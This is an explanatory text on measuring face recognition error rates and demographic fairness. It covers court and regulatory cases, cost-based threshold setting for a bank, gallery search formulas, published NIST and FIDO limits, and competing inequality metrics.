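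The argument resumed in January 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini published their test of how well Amazon's software labels people's sex. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that they had tested face analysis instead of recognition, had used an outdated version and had not given their threshold. He added that nobody can judge such a system from "a single absolute number". These are fair demands that match several parts of a measurable target, but his own evidence fell short of them. He reported that Amazon found no false matches when it compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a set of a million images at a threshold of 99, but he did not report how many true matches the service missed at that setting.

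### A duty to look

The British case Bridges shows that an organisation can lose a dispute about unfairness even if nobody has found a gap in accuracy between groups. South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events from 2017 to 2019, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, took the force to court. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), he won on three of five grounds. One was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes.

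A lower court had rejected the claim that the police breached the public sector equality duty, because nobody had shown a reason to suspect the software. The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), thought this put "the cart before the horse". The duty concerns process, so the police had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and they had never done so. The judges also noted that they had no clear evidence of bias. They did not accept the officers' review of each alert as a substitute, partly because people misidentify faces too. The fact that the police were only running a trial did not excuse them.

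The force's figures came from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. Women accounted for 84 of the false alerts and men for 124, and 98.5 per cent of the people falsely flagged were "white north European". The officer concluded that he had seen no bias. But the system deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert, so nobody knew how many women and men had passed the cameras. If women made up 40 per cent of the crowd, the two sexes had about the same false alert rate. If they made up 20 per cent, the women's rate was about 2.7 times the men's.

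The manufacturer's witness told the court that the training data held roughly equal numbers of men and women and a "comprehensive and representative mix" of ethnicities, but the company kept the details secret. The judges found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty. The police could have commissioned a test without those details, using volunteers whose sex and origin they knew. NIST measures gaps between groups without access to any developer's training data.

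South Wales Police's published procedures limited false alerts to 1 in 1,000, according to the lower court's 2019 *Judgment Approved by the court for handing down*. Over 500,000 faces, that target allows about 500 false alerts but doesn't limit how many fall on one group. If they all fell on a group that made up 5 per cent of the crowd, 1 in 50 of its members would be falsely flagged.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had no target. According to the FTC, the company's first supplier stated in writing that it made no promises about accuracy, and Rite Aid deployed the system anyway without asking for test results. In one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single watchlist picture, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. The FTC also alleged that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones, and that the company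 had no procedure for tracking them. Any target would have required the company to count its false positives.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company must test any such system it uses after its five-year ban, both before deployment and at least once a year, in conditions like those of real use. The test must measure the rate of wrong results and any statistically significant variation by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination. The company must stop using the system if it lacks sound evidence of accuracy or cannot promptly remove a risk of substantial harm.

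This covers most of the parts of a measurable target, but it includes no limit. Statistical significance cannot replace a limit, because a trivial gap is significant with millions of comparisons, while a large gap may not be with a few hundred. The EU AI Act similarly requires an appropriate level of accuracy in high-risk systems without giving a figure.

### How much vagueness explains

Vague goals did not cause the gaps in error rates in these cases. If IntelliVision had described its software more precisely, the similarity scores would have been the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* traces the harm to unbalanced training data, other factors that developers find harder to control, and the way people use the results. A precise target can only reveal a gap, which someone then has to close.

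Some accusations of unfairness would also remain even if the service met its target for every group. The federation notes that Rite Aid put face recognition mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations. If the false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000 visits for everybody, but people in one group walked past the cameras four times as often as other people, that group would get four times as many false alarms per person. A limit on the algorithm also can't prevent police from misusing it. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence. He is one of at least nine people, most of them Black, whose wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to face recognition as of March 2026.

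People also argue over precise numbers. The dispute over the British police's database search tool was about an exact threshold. The ACLU thought a stricter setting for Rekognition would not remove the danger of face surveillance, and it wanted Congress to halt police use. Careful people also disagree about what fairness means. The federation counts any higher error rate for a group as bias, while Ferguson left the question open.

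An organisation that has not written down which errors count, and for whom, is less likely to measure a gap in error rates between groups, so the gap can last until a campaigner, regulator or customer finds it. By then outsiders have chosen the test, and the organisation has no earlier commitment to point to. Amazon was in this position in 2018. If the organisation sets a written limit, people can debate whether it is strict enough before the service is tested, and the test can then show whether the service met it.

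The cases can't show how often a vague goal leads to a dispute, because a vague goal that nobody challenges leaves no court record.

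## Turning a business need into error limits

A bank should base its limit for each kind of error on what happens after that error and on how often the service has the chance to make it.

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts from home. An applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the service compares the two faces. In this fictional example, 2,000,000 genuine people apply in a year, and 20,000 impostors try to open an account with somebody else's document. At an FNMR of 1 per cent, the service refuses 20,000 genuine people. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, it accepts about two casual impostors, who show their own faces and hope to pass.

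### Putting a price on each mistake

When the service refuses a genuine applicant, a member of staff may have to check her identity in a video call, and some applicants will give up and go to another bank. When it accepts an impostor, the bank may lose money on loans and overdrafts, and the person named on the document may spend months clearing up the debts. The bank estimates an average cost for each mistake, multiplies it by the number of times it expects the mistake, and adds the two results:

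expected cost = G × FNMR × R + I × FMR × A

G is the number of genuine applicants and I the number of impostor attempts. R is the cost of refusing a genuine applicant and A the cost of accepting an impostor. The threshold affects only the two error rates. Suppose the supplier's tests show these four operating points:

| FMR | FNMR | Genuine people refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 6,000 | 200 |
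| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 40,000 | 0.2 |

The bank can now work out the yearly cost of each point under different assumptions about R and A:

| FMR | R = $10, A = $20,000 | R = $100, A = $20,000 | R = $10, A = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4,060,000 | $4,600,000 | $40,060,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $1,400,000 | $4,100,000 |
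| 1 in 10,000 | $240,000 | $2,040,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $404,000 | $4,004,000 | $440,000 |

If a refusal costs $10 and an impostor costs $20,000, the total cost is lowest at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. If a refusal costs $100 instead, the best FMR is 1 in 1,000. If a refusal costs $10 but an impostor costs $200,000, perhaps because criminals want the accounts for laundering money, the best FMR is 1 in 100,000.

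These costs are guesses, but the bank does not need them to be exact. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 refuses 10,000 more genuine people and stops 18 more impostors, which is worth doing if an impostor costs more than about 560 times as much as a refusal. The next step, to 1 in 100,000, refuses another 20,000 people and stops fewer than two more impostors, so it is worth taking only if an impostor costs more than about 11,000 times as much. If the ratio is between 560 and 11,000, the bank should choose 1 in 10,000.

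The number of impostors is harder to estimate, because the bank knows only about the ones it catches. Ten times as many attempts would affect the answer as much as a tenfold rise in the cost of each impostor. Attempts may also rise if criminals hear that the service is easy to fool.

The choice of threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts. A refusal may cost the bank $10 for a video call and the applicant $90 in lost time and trouble. A bank that counts only its own $10 will choose the stricter threshold, and more applicants will bear the $90. The bank can also reduce the harm of a strict threshold by offering refused applicants a video call within minutes instead of a rejection email, so that fewer of them give up.

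Once the bank has chosen a point, it can set limits of at most 1 in 10,000 for the FMR and at most 1 per cent for the FNMR, both at the same threshold. A supplier that offers an FNMR of 0.4 per cent at the same FMR would save the bank 12,000 refusals, or $120,000, a year, so the bank should be willing to pay roughly that much extra. Staffing can require a tighter limit than cost does. If the bank can handle only 15,000 video calls a year, it needs an FNMR of 0.75 per cent or less.

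Other services have a different mix of people. NIST gives the example of a face check for dispensing drugs, with hundreds of checks a day and hardly any impostors. A false non-match there is an inconvenience, but a false match can allow prescription fraud. At a stadium with a watchlist, hardly anyone searched is on the list, so nearly every search could cause a false alarm. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (Lai and Yanushkevich, 2020) proposes a cost assessment for border watchlists, where a system has to detect threats early without offending innocent travellers.

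### Searching for people who already have an account

The bank also searches for each new face among its existing customers, to check whether the applicant already has an account under another name. Suppose it has 1,000,000 customers, and none of the 2,000,000 genuine applicants is already a customer.

A search for somebody outside the gallery returns nobody only if all N comparisons score below the threshold. Each does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − FMR)^N, which gives the formula that showed earlier how small false match rates add up in a search:

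FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of 1 in a million, the size of the gallery makes this difference:

| People in the gallery | Searches for unenrolled people that return somebody |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% |

So the bank's searches would wrongly flag about 1,260,000 of its 2,000,000 genuine applicants, even at an FMR 100 times lower than the one it chose for checking documents. At the document-checking threshold, each search would return about 100 strangers.

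While N × FMR is far below 1, FPIR is approximately N × FMR. The bank can turn this round to find the FMR it needs:

FMR ≈ FPIR / N

An FPIR of 1 in 1,000 with a million customers requires an FMR of about 1 in a billion. The search therefore needs its own, much higher threshold, which will miss more of the people who do have a second account. Even then, staff will have about 2,000 false alarms a year to review. If all the applicants become customers, the gallery will hold 3,000,000 people after a year, and the FPIR will triple unless the bank raises the threshold again, so a limit on FPIR means little unless it states the gallery size.

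NIST notes that owners often set the threshold on the supplier's advice, using the supplier's figures for the FPIR expected at each threshold and gallery size. The supplier gets these figures from its own trials, and the people in those trials may differ from the bank's customers. NIST suggests running a large batch of searches on the finished system before relying on those figures.

Larger galleries also reduce accuracy in searches without a threshold, such as police searches that return the most similar faces. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises tests on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of searches that put the right person first fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in gallery size. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong look-alike, while the right person's score hardly changes.

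### When the gallery formula fails

The formula does not work for every search algorithm. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most algorithms make N separate comparisons and sort the scores, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust the scores based on the rest of the gallery, which can keep the highest scores among strangers at about the same level however large the gallery is. Others organize the gallery in advance as a graph or index and compare a new face with only some of the entries.

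With such algorithms, FPIR can stay flat as the gallery grows, but this means the score for a pair of faces may depend on who else is in the gallery. Deleting one person may also be complicated, which matters when a former customer asks the bank to erase her picture. The FPIR of these algorithms cannot be calculated from their FMR, so the bank has to measure it by running searches.

A different problem affects algorithms that do make N separate comparisons. The formula uses one FMR for the whole gallery. NIST reports wide agreement that this is reasonable for fingerprints and irises. For faces, it adds up the contributions of the different groups in the gallery:

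FPIR for group i ≈ n₁ × FMRᵢ₁ + n₂ × FMRᵢ₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group 1. Suppose false matches happen only within groups, and every group has the same FMR of 1 in 100 million. An applicant from a group with 300,000 customers then has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, while an applicant from a group with 10,000 customers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The gap comes entirely from the number of customers in each group.

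In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) ran the ArcFace model on galleries with different mixtures of women and men from a public collection of photographs. The mixture had a very large effect on the gap in errors between the sexes in searches, even where the gap in one-to-one comparisons was smaller. A bank whose mix of customers changes should therefore expect its false alarms to shift between groups even if it never updates the software.

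N also has to account for multiple images of the same person. NIST's test gallery holds about two images per person, and the algorithms have no information about which images show the same person. If a bank keeps three pictures of each customer, a stranger has up to three chances to match each customer, though these chances are not independent because the pictures show the same face.

### Limits that others have published

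A bank can start from the limits in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's rules for checking who somebody is before opening an account. Federal agencies use these rules, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. For a comparison with a claimed identity, the guidelines require an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of at most 1 in 100, with further limits for each demographic group. For a search, they require an FPIR of at most 1 in 1,000.

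The search test must use a gallery at least 90 per cent as large as the one in service or planned. Without that rule, a supplier could pass by testing with 100,000 faces at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, but the same threshold would produce an FPIR of 1 in 100 with the bank's million customers. The bank has to add its own limit on how many duplicates a search may miss, because the rules contain none and a search that never returned anybody would pass.

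A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers people who log in to an existing account. It keeps the FMR limit of 1 in 10,000 but recommends, rather than requires, an FNMR below 5 per cent, since a customer can usually try again or use another method. The service must always offer a method that does not use the face, and must accept the face only together with something the customer owns, such as a registered phone. After 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if the system detects spoofs well enough, the service must disable face login. An impostor who used all 100 attempts at that FMR limit would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of passing the face check with their own face.

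The FIDO Alliance certifies products at several levels. The four BioLevels are for the readers that people use to log in, and the two remote identity levels are for checks like the bank's. Its limits concern whole transactions, so they use the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR). The last column shows the largest permitted share of spoofs, such as printed photographs and masks, that get through:

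| Certificate | People in the accuracy test | FAR | FRR | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 7% |
| Remote identity, Level 1 | 25 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 7% for each kind, 4% overall |
| Remote identity, Level 2 | 100 | 1 in 3,000 | 7%, or 5% with a digital portrait | 7% for each kind, 4% overall |

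The FAR figures for BioLevels 1+ and 2 come from the alliance's summary table. Its running text swaps them, but the table fits the test sizes, since 25 people are too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. The lower FRR limit for remote identity applies when the service reads a digital portrait from the document, such as one on a passport chip, instead of using a photograph of the page.

A service that only just met remote identity Level 1 would accept about 200 of the bank's 20,000 impostors and refuse 140,000 genuine applicants. One that only just met Level 2 would accept about seven impostors. Most certified products should do better, because the alliance allows for chance in its tests and suppliers aim well inside the limits to be sure of passing. Suppliers at both levels must also declare a FAR of 1 in 10,000 or better, but they support that figure with their own documented tests,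 and the laboratory confirms only the weaker certification limit. A buyer should ask which of the two figures it is relying on.

None of these limits comes from a particular bank's losses. NIST tightened its limit on false matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 because the technology had improved and other standards, including the FIDO Alliance's, were already stricter, as Biometric Update reported in 2023. Algorithms have since done much better than the new limit requires in some tests. In March 2026 Biometric Update described one that ranked 112th of more than 350 in a NIST test on border photographs, with an FNMR of 1.08 per cent at an FMR of 1 in a million, 100 times stricter than the rule. Selfies compared with small document portraits may be harder, but an FMR of 1 in 100,000 is not necessarily too strict for a bank that needs it.

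Certificates can also lag behind the rules. In March 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for checking services against the 2025 rules on opening accounts. Organisations certified under the previous version can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

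### What these limits leave out

The bank's estimate of two accepted impostors covers only impostors who show their own faces. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 instead use a mask, a printed photograph or a video of the document's owner. A good spoof scores like the real person, so a lower FMR does little to stop it. Temoshok and colleagues require the service to let through fewer than 7 per cent of spoofs. At that limit about 70 impostors would get in, and making the FMR ten times stricter would stop fewer than two more. The expected-cost formula needs a third term for spoofs, with its own volume and error rate.

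In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a forged video, often made with generative AI, into the connection between the phone and the server. Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for signs such as a virtual camera, test their detection software against available forgeries, and document how many it misses, but they set no maximum for the misses. According to Biometric Update, Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, says these attacks have multiplied very quickly, helped by online communities that explain how to carry them out, one of which has 45,000 users.

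An impostor can also choose whom to impersonate. A criminal with 1,000 stolen documents can use ordinary face recognition software to find the owner who looks most like him. If that software ranks faces much as the bank's does, the gallery formula gives his chance of passing, with the stolen documents as the gallery:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

That is almost a thousand times the chance for a casual impostor with one document, and with 10,000 documents the chance would be 63 per cent. Relatives are another source of look-alikes. An average FMR for strangers doesn't show how well algorithms tell twins apart, which NIST (2022) studied separately.

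For genuine applicants, the FNMR leaves out failures to acquire, and at a rate of 4 per cent the bank would lose 80,000 applicants to them. Temoshok and colleagues allow automated document checks to reject up to 10 per cent of genuine documents. At that limit the bank would turn away 200,000 genuine applicants, ten times as many as the face comparison would at its own limit. To know how many genuine people it refuses, a bank has to set a limit for the whole process as well as for the face comparison.

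Some harms do not fit the formula. R is an average, so it gives twenty refusals of one person the same weight as one refusal each for twenty people. A single refusal does little harm to most people, but someone rejected by every bank's software may have no way to receive wages. A wrongful arrest after a police face search is worse, and any value assigned to it would be arbitrary.

The bank can handle such harms with a rule that applies regardless of the averages, such as never letting software alone give an applicant a final refusal. Temoshok and colleagues require part of this. If a search suggests that an applicant already has an account, a person must review the result before the service declines her. If her face fails to match her own document, they only recommend offering help from a trained member of staff who can identify her in another way. They list people who may need this help,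 including older people, people with disabilities and people who are homeless. Reviewers must pass a yearly assessment in comparing faces, and their training must cover relatives and twins.

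## What equal performance across groups can mean

The bank's limits so far apply to all applicants together, so a service could meet them even if one group fared much worse than the rest. No real service would have identical error rates for every group, if only because of chance. A rule therefore has to state how much inequality it allows and how to measure it. Researchers and regulators use several measures, and the choice of measure can change which service counts as fairest.

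Suppose three fictional suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each offer the bank a service. The bank tests each service at one threshold on four groups of equal size, and pairs strangers only within the same group.

| Error rate | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, FMR per 100,000 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Birch, FMR per 100,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
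| Cedar, FMR per 100,000 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Alder, FNMR | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Birch, FNMR | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| Cedar, FNMR | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

### Six criteria on one table

The simplest rule sets the same maximum error rates for every group. The bank has already chosen an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000) and an FNMR of at most 1 per cent. Alder exceeds both limits in all four groups, while Birch and Cedar meet both limits in every group.

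A margin against the overall rate compares each group with the service's own average. With a margin of 25 per cent, no group's rate may be more than 1.25 times the overall rate. Alder and Cedar pass on FMR, because their highest group rates are 1.16 times (22 / 19) and 1.23 times (8 / 6.5) their overall rates. Birch fails on FMR, because its highest group rate is twice its overall rate (9 / 4.5). All three pass on FNMR.

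The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group rate by the lowest. For false matches, it is 1.4 for Alder, 3 for Birch and 4 for Cedar. Cedar has the highest ratio because its false match rate for younger men is unusually low.

Another measure divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the group rates. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product:

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

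It suits rates that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, because it rises less than an ordinary average does when one rate is very high. The result is 1.17 for Alder, 1.41 for Cedar and 2.28 for Birch.

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income. For error rates it is

Gini = (sum of the differences between every pair of groups) / (n × (n − 1) × average rate)

This version includes a correction for small numbers of groups. It gives 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. Birch's four groups form six pairs. The rates differ by 6 in three pairs and are equal in the other three, so its coefficient for false matches is 18 / (4 × 3 × 4.5) = 0.33. Cedar's is 0.23 and Alder's is 0.09.

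The sixth criterion comes from de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*. They take the largest gap in FMR between any two groups and the largest gap in FNMR, and weight the two:

Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − (α × largest FMR gap + (1 − α) × largest FNMR gap)

A perfectly equal service scores 1. The owner of the service chooses the weight α, which lies between 0 and 1. They suggest a low α for a bank's cash machines, where wrongly refusing customers is the main concern, and a high α for border control, where false matches matter more. With α at 0.5, Birch scores 0.9995, Cedar 0.9990 and Alder 0.9980.

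| Criterion | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, both errors | Fails | Passes | Passes | Birch and Cedar |
| Worst group against overall FMR | 1.16 | 2.00 | 1.23 | Alder |
| Worst-to-best ratio, FMR | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Alder |
| Worst over geometric mean, FMR | 1.17 | 2.28 | 1.41 | Alder |
| Gini coefficient, FMR | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.23 | Alder |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate, both errors | 0.9980 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | Birch |

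### Why the criteria disagree

Alder comes first on four of the six criteria, although both of its rivals make fewer errors of both kinds in every group. Those four criteria only compare groups with one another, so a service can do well on them by being equally inaccurate for every group. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a service that declares every pair a non-match, so its FNMR is 100 per cent and its FMR is zero in every group. According to Biometric Update, NIST faced the same difficulty in its 2022 draft report and did not want an algorithm that was less accurate for both groups to rank above one with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for the other.

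A service can pass a relative test by getting worse. If Birch's FMR for the other three groups rose from 3 to 7 in 100,000, its overall rate would be 7.5, and the older women's rate of 9 would be 1.2 times as high. Birch would then be within the 25 per cent margin, although its rate for older women would not have improved.

An improvement can also make a service fail a target it previously met. Suppose a service has an overall FNMR of 1 per cent and a rate of 1.2 per cent for one group, which is within the margin. An update cuts the overall rate to 0.6 per cent and the group's rate to 0.9 per cent. The group is better off, but its limit has dropped to 0.75 per cent, so the service fails. People who think every group should share in the gains will want this result, but those who care only about how often people suffer errors will not.

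Birch ranks first on the Fairness Discrepancy Rate for a different reason. The largest FMR gap is 6 in 100,000 for all three suppliers, so only the FNMR gaps, which are 17 to 67 times larger, affect the ranking. Howard and colleagues found that FNMR gaps also dominated the result in real data when they applied the formula to 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 study. The FMR gap typically made up half of the result only once α reached 0.99. A border agency that set α to 0.9 to emphasise false matches would still be judging mostly by false non-matches.

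Differences and ratios between groups' error rates can give opposite impressions of the same software. The large ratios in NIST's tests often reflect absolute differences below 1 percentage point, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. For rare errors such as false matches, a ratio is more informative, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points is negligible for a false non-match rate but enormous for a false match rate. A ratio doesn't show whether the rates are high enough to matter, so a maximum error rate is also needed.

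NIST researchers proposed a measure based on ratios in 2021, the Inequity Rate:

Inequity Rate = (worst-to-best ratio for FMR)^α × (worst-to-best ratio for FNMR)^(1 − α)

With α at 0.5, the measure is 1.3 for Alder, 2.1 for Birch and 2.3 for Cedar. Howard and colleagues object that it has no upper limit and is undefined when the best group has no errors. The geometric mean also has trouble with zeros, since a single group with no errors makes it zero.

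The Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) is a weighted average of two Gini coefficients, one for false match rates and one for false non-match rates. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it still works when some groups have no errors. A tester could manipulate it by merging groups. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the Gini coefficient is 0.25, but merging the first two gives 10 and 10, and the coefficient drops to 0. A contract that uses GARBE therefore has to specify the groups in advance.

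Howard and colleagues recommend comparing suppliers on accuracy and equality together. They discarded any algorithm that another beat on both, which left 9 of the 126. One of the nine, from the Chinese company Didi, had an overall FNMR of about 0.22 per cent and a GARBE of about 0.54. Another, from Intellifusion, had a worse FNMR of about 0.38 per cent and a better GARBE of about 0.37. The buyer still has to choose between them. The method would not help the bank much, because it would keep all three of the bank's suppliers, including Alder.

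Researchers have not settled on one measure of equal performance. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a paper on face verification, lists four that combine the two error rates into one number. If the bank wants only one rule, it should choose the ceiling, since a supplier can't meet a ceiling by making the service worse for other people. A margin is useful as a second rule, because a ceiling allows any gap between groups that are below it. Birch's FMR for older women is three times its FMR for everyone else, but still under the ceiling.

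Equal error rates can also leave alerts less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unlisted visitors and correctly flag 90 per cent of listed ones in each of two groups of 10,000 people. The first group includes ten people on the watchlist and the second includes one. About 47 per cent of the alerts are right in the first group and about 8 per cent in the second, so a guard who trusts all alerts equally will be wrong more often about flagged people in the second group. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel describe equal error rates and equally reliable results as two separate criteria. A service generally can't satisfy both when the groups contain different proportions of listed people.

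### What the international standard fixes

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (October 2024), requires testers to write a plan before testing. The plan must specify the groups, the error rates, the measure of inequality, the size of gap that matters and the number of people needed.

The standard defines a gap between two groups as either a difference or a ratio. If one group has an FNMR of 10 per cent and another has 20 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points or a factor of 2. For more than two groups, the standard gives two measures. One is the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates, and the other is the Gini coefficient. NIST describes both measures as mandatory under the standard. Other clauses cover searches, failures to enrol or acquire, transaction times and statistical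 uncertainty. Testers also have to report how the service manages its threshold.

ISO/IEC do not specify how much inequality is acceptable and leave that to regulators and buyers. Alder, Birch and Cedar could all truthfully say that a laboratory had tested them to the standard, so a buyer who asks only for such a test has not set a limit on inequality.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also set no limit on how much performance may differ between groups, because they found no legal or technical basis for one. They considered a guideline from American employment law, which treats a 20 per cent difference in selection rates between groups as a sign of discrimination, but rejected it as unrealistic for face recognition.

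### Two rules with numbers

In NIST's rules for opening accounts, Temoshok and colleagues require that performance for any demographic group be at most 25 per cent worse than for the overall population. If the overall FNMR is 0.6 per cent, no group's FNMR may exceed 0.75 per cent. If the overall FMR is 1 in 10,000, no group's FMR may exceed 1.25 in 10,000 (1 in 8,000).

The service must use one fixed threshold because, according to the rules, changing it for each group is "not feasible". The groups must cover sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. Independent testers must periodically test the algorithms, following ISO/IEC 19795-10, and the service must publish at least a summary of the results.

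The 25 per cent rule applies on top of NIST's overall limits, which are the same as the bank's. Of the three suppliers, only Cedar complies. Alder's overall rates are too high, and Birch fails because of its false matches among older women. Yet Birch and Cedar have almost the same FMR for older women, and Birch would wrongly refuse about 5,000 of the bank's 2,000,000 genuine applicants a year, compared with about 16,000 for Cedar. The rule does give Birch a reason to reduce its gap, which a ceiling would not.

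The gap the rule allows depends on the number and relative sizes of the groups. With two equal-sized groups, the worse rate can be up to 1.67 times the better one, because the worse group also raises the average. With four equal-sized groups, three can have up to five times the rate of the fourth. A small group has almost no effect on the average, so its rate can be at most about 1.25 times everyone else's.

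The FIDO Alliance uses a ceiling in an optional extra test for products that seek its certificates. The false reject rate must be below 6 per cent in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups, at the same operating point as the main test. The laboratory tests at least 245 people, who report their own age, gender and skin tone. People may record their gender as "other", but the laboratory leaves them out of the gender comparison because there are too few.

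The alliance chose an upper limit because each group may contain only about 50 people, too few for reliable comparisons between groups. It used simulations to pick 6 per cent, so that chance alone would make a group look different less than 5 per cent of the time. For remote identity checks that rely on a photograph of the document, the 6 per cent limit is stricter than the overall limit of 7 per cent, although the two limits use different confidence margins.

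The test does not cover false acceptances. A product could wrongly accept strangers 50 times as often in one group as in another and still pass, and NIST found the large gaps in false matches. Fifty people form only 1,225 pairs, too few to measure an error that happens once in 10,000 comparisons. The test also does not limit gaps between groups whose false reject rates are below its ceiling, so a product could pass with a rate of 0.5 per cent in one age group and 4 per cent in another.

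*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), done with the US General Services Administration, likewise assessed only false negatives. False negatives are a sensible measure for a study of access to government services, but they can't show whether some groups are easier to impersonate.

### Whether algorithms can meet the 25 per cent rule

Some algorithms can probably keep every group's false non-match rate within 1.25 times the overall rate. In results NIST published in 2022, the worst group's rate was almost always between 1 and 2 times the geometric mean, according to Biometric Update. For false matches, the worst group's rate ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300 times the geometric mean. The rule uses the overall rate instead of the geometric mean, so the two are not directly comparable, but a group at 6 times the geometric mean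 will almost always be well over 1.25 times the overall rate.

NIST's 50 narrow groups also show larger gaps than a split by sex alone would. But with most algorithms in 2019, women had two to five times the FMR of men. In a test with equal numbers of female and male pairs, the women's rate would then be 1.33 to 1.67 times the overall rate, and even 1.33 times breaks the rule.

The rule would limit the Innovatrics algorithm that Grother presented in 2026 to an FMR of about 1 in 27,000 for each group. Its FMR was about 7 times that limit for Indian men aged 20 to 35 and about 17 times for Ghanaian men of the same age. The rule does not list country of birth as a category, so a tester who looked only at sex, age and skin tone would find smaller gaps, and averaging over broad groups would hide part of what remained.

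Laboratories have begun to offer the necessary tests. NIST accredited BixeLab in February 2025, the first laboratory accredited for ISO/IEC 19795-10, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*. iBeta had also received accreditation by June. Its director of biometrics, Ryan Borgstrom, says in Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias* that the standard lets suppliers "showcase demographic fairness" through agreed metrics. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can run the test properly, not that products pass it.

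NIST's evidence suggests that most algorithms would break the rule on false matches in a test large enough to measure them. A test too small to produce any false matches would show no gap between groups, so a weak product could pass. A buyer who sees a claim of compliance should therefore ask how many false matches the laboratory counted in each group.

### One threshold when scores differ

The difficulty with false matches comes from how strangers' scores are distributed. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve, and one group's curve sits half a standard deviation higher than everyone else's. A shared threshold is then half a standard deviation closer to that group's average. The table shows the effect at three thresholds.

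| FMR for everyone else | Threshold, in standard deviations above their average | Threshold above the affected group's average | FMR for the affected group | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 3.4 in 100 | about 3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.22 | 6.4 in 10,000 | about 6 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 10.5 in 1,000,000 | about 10 times |

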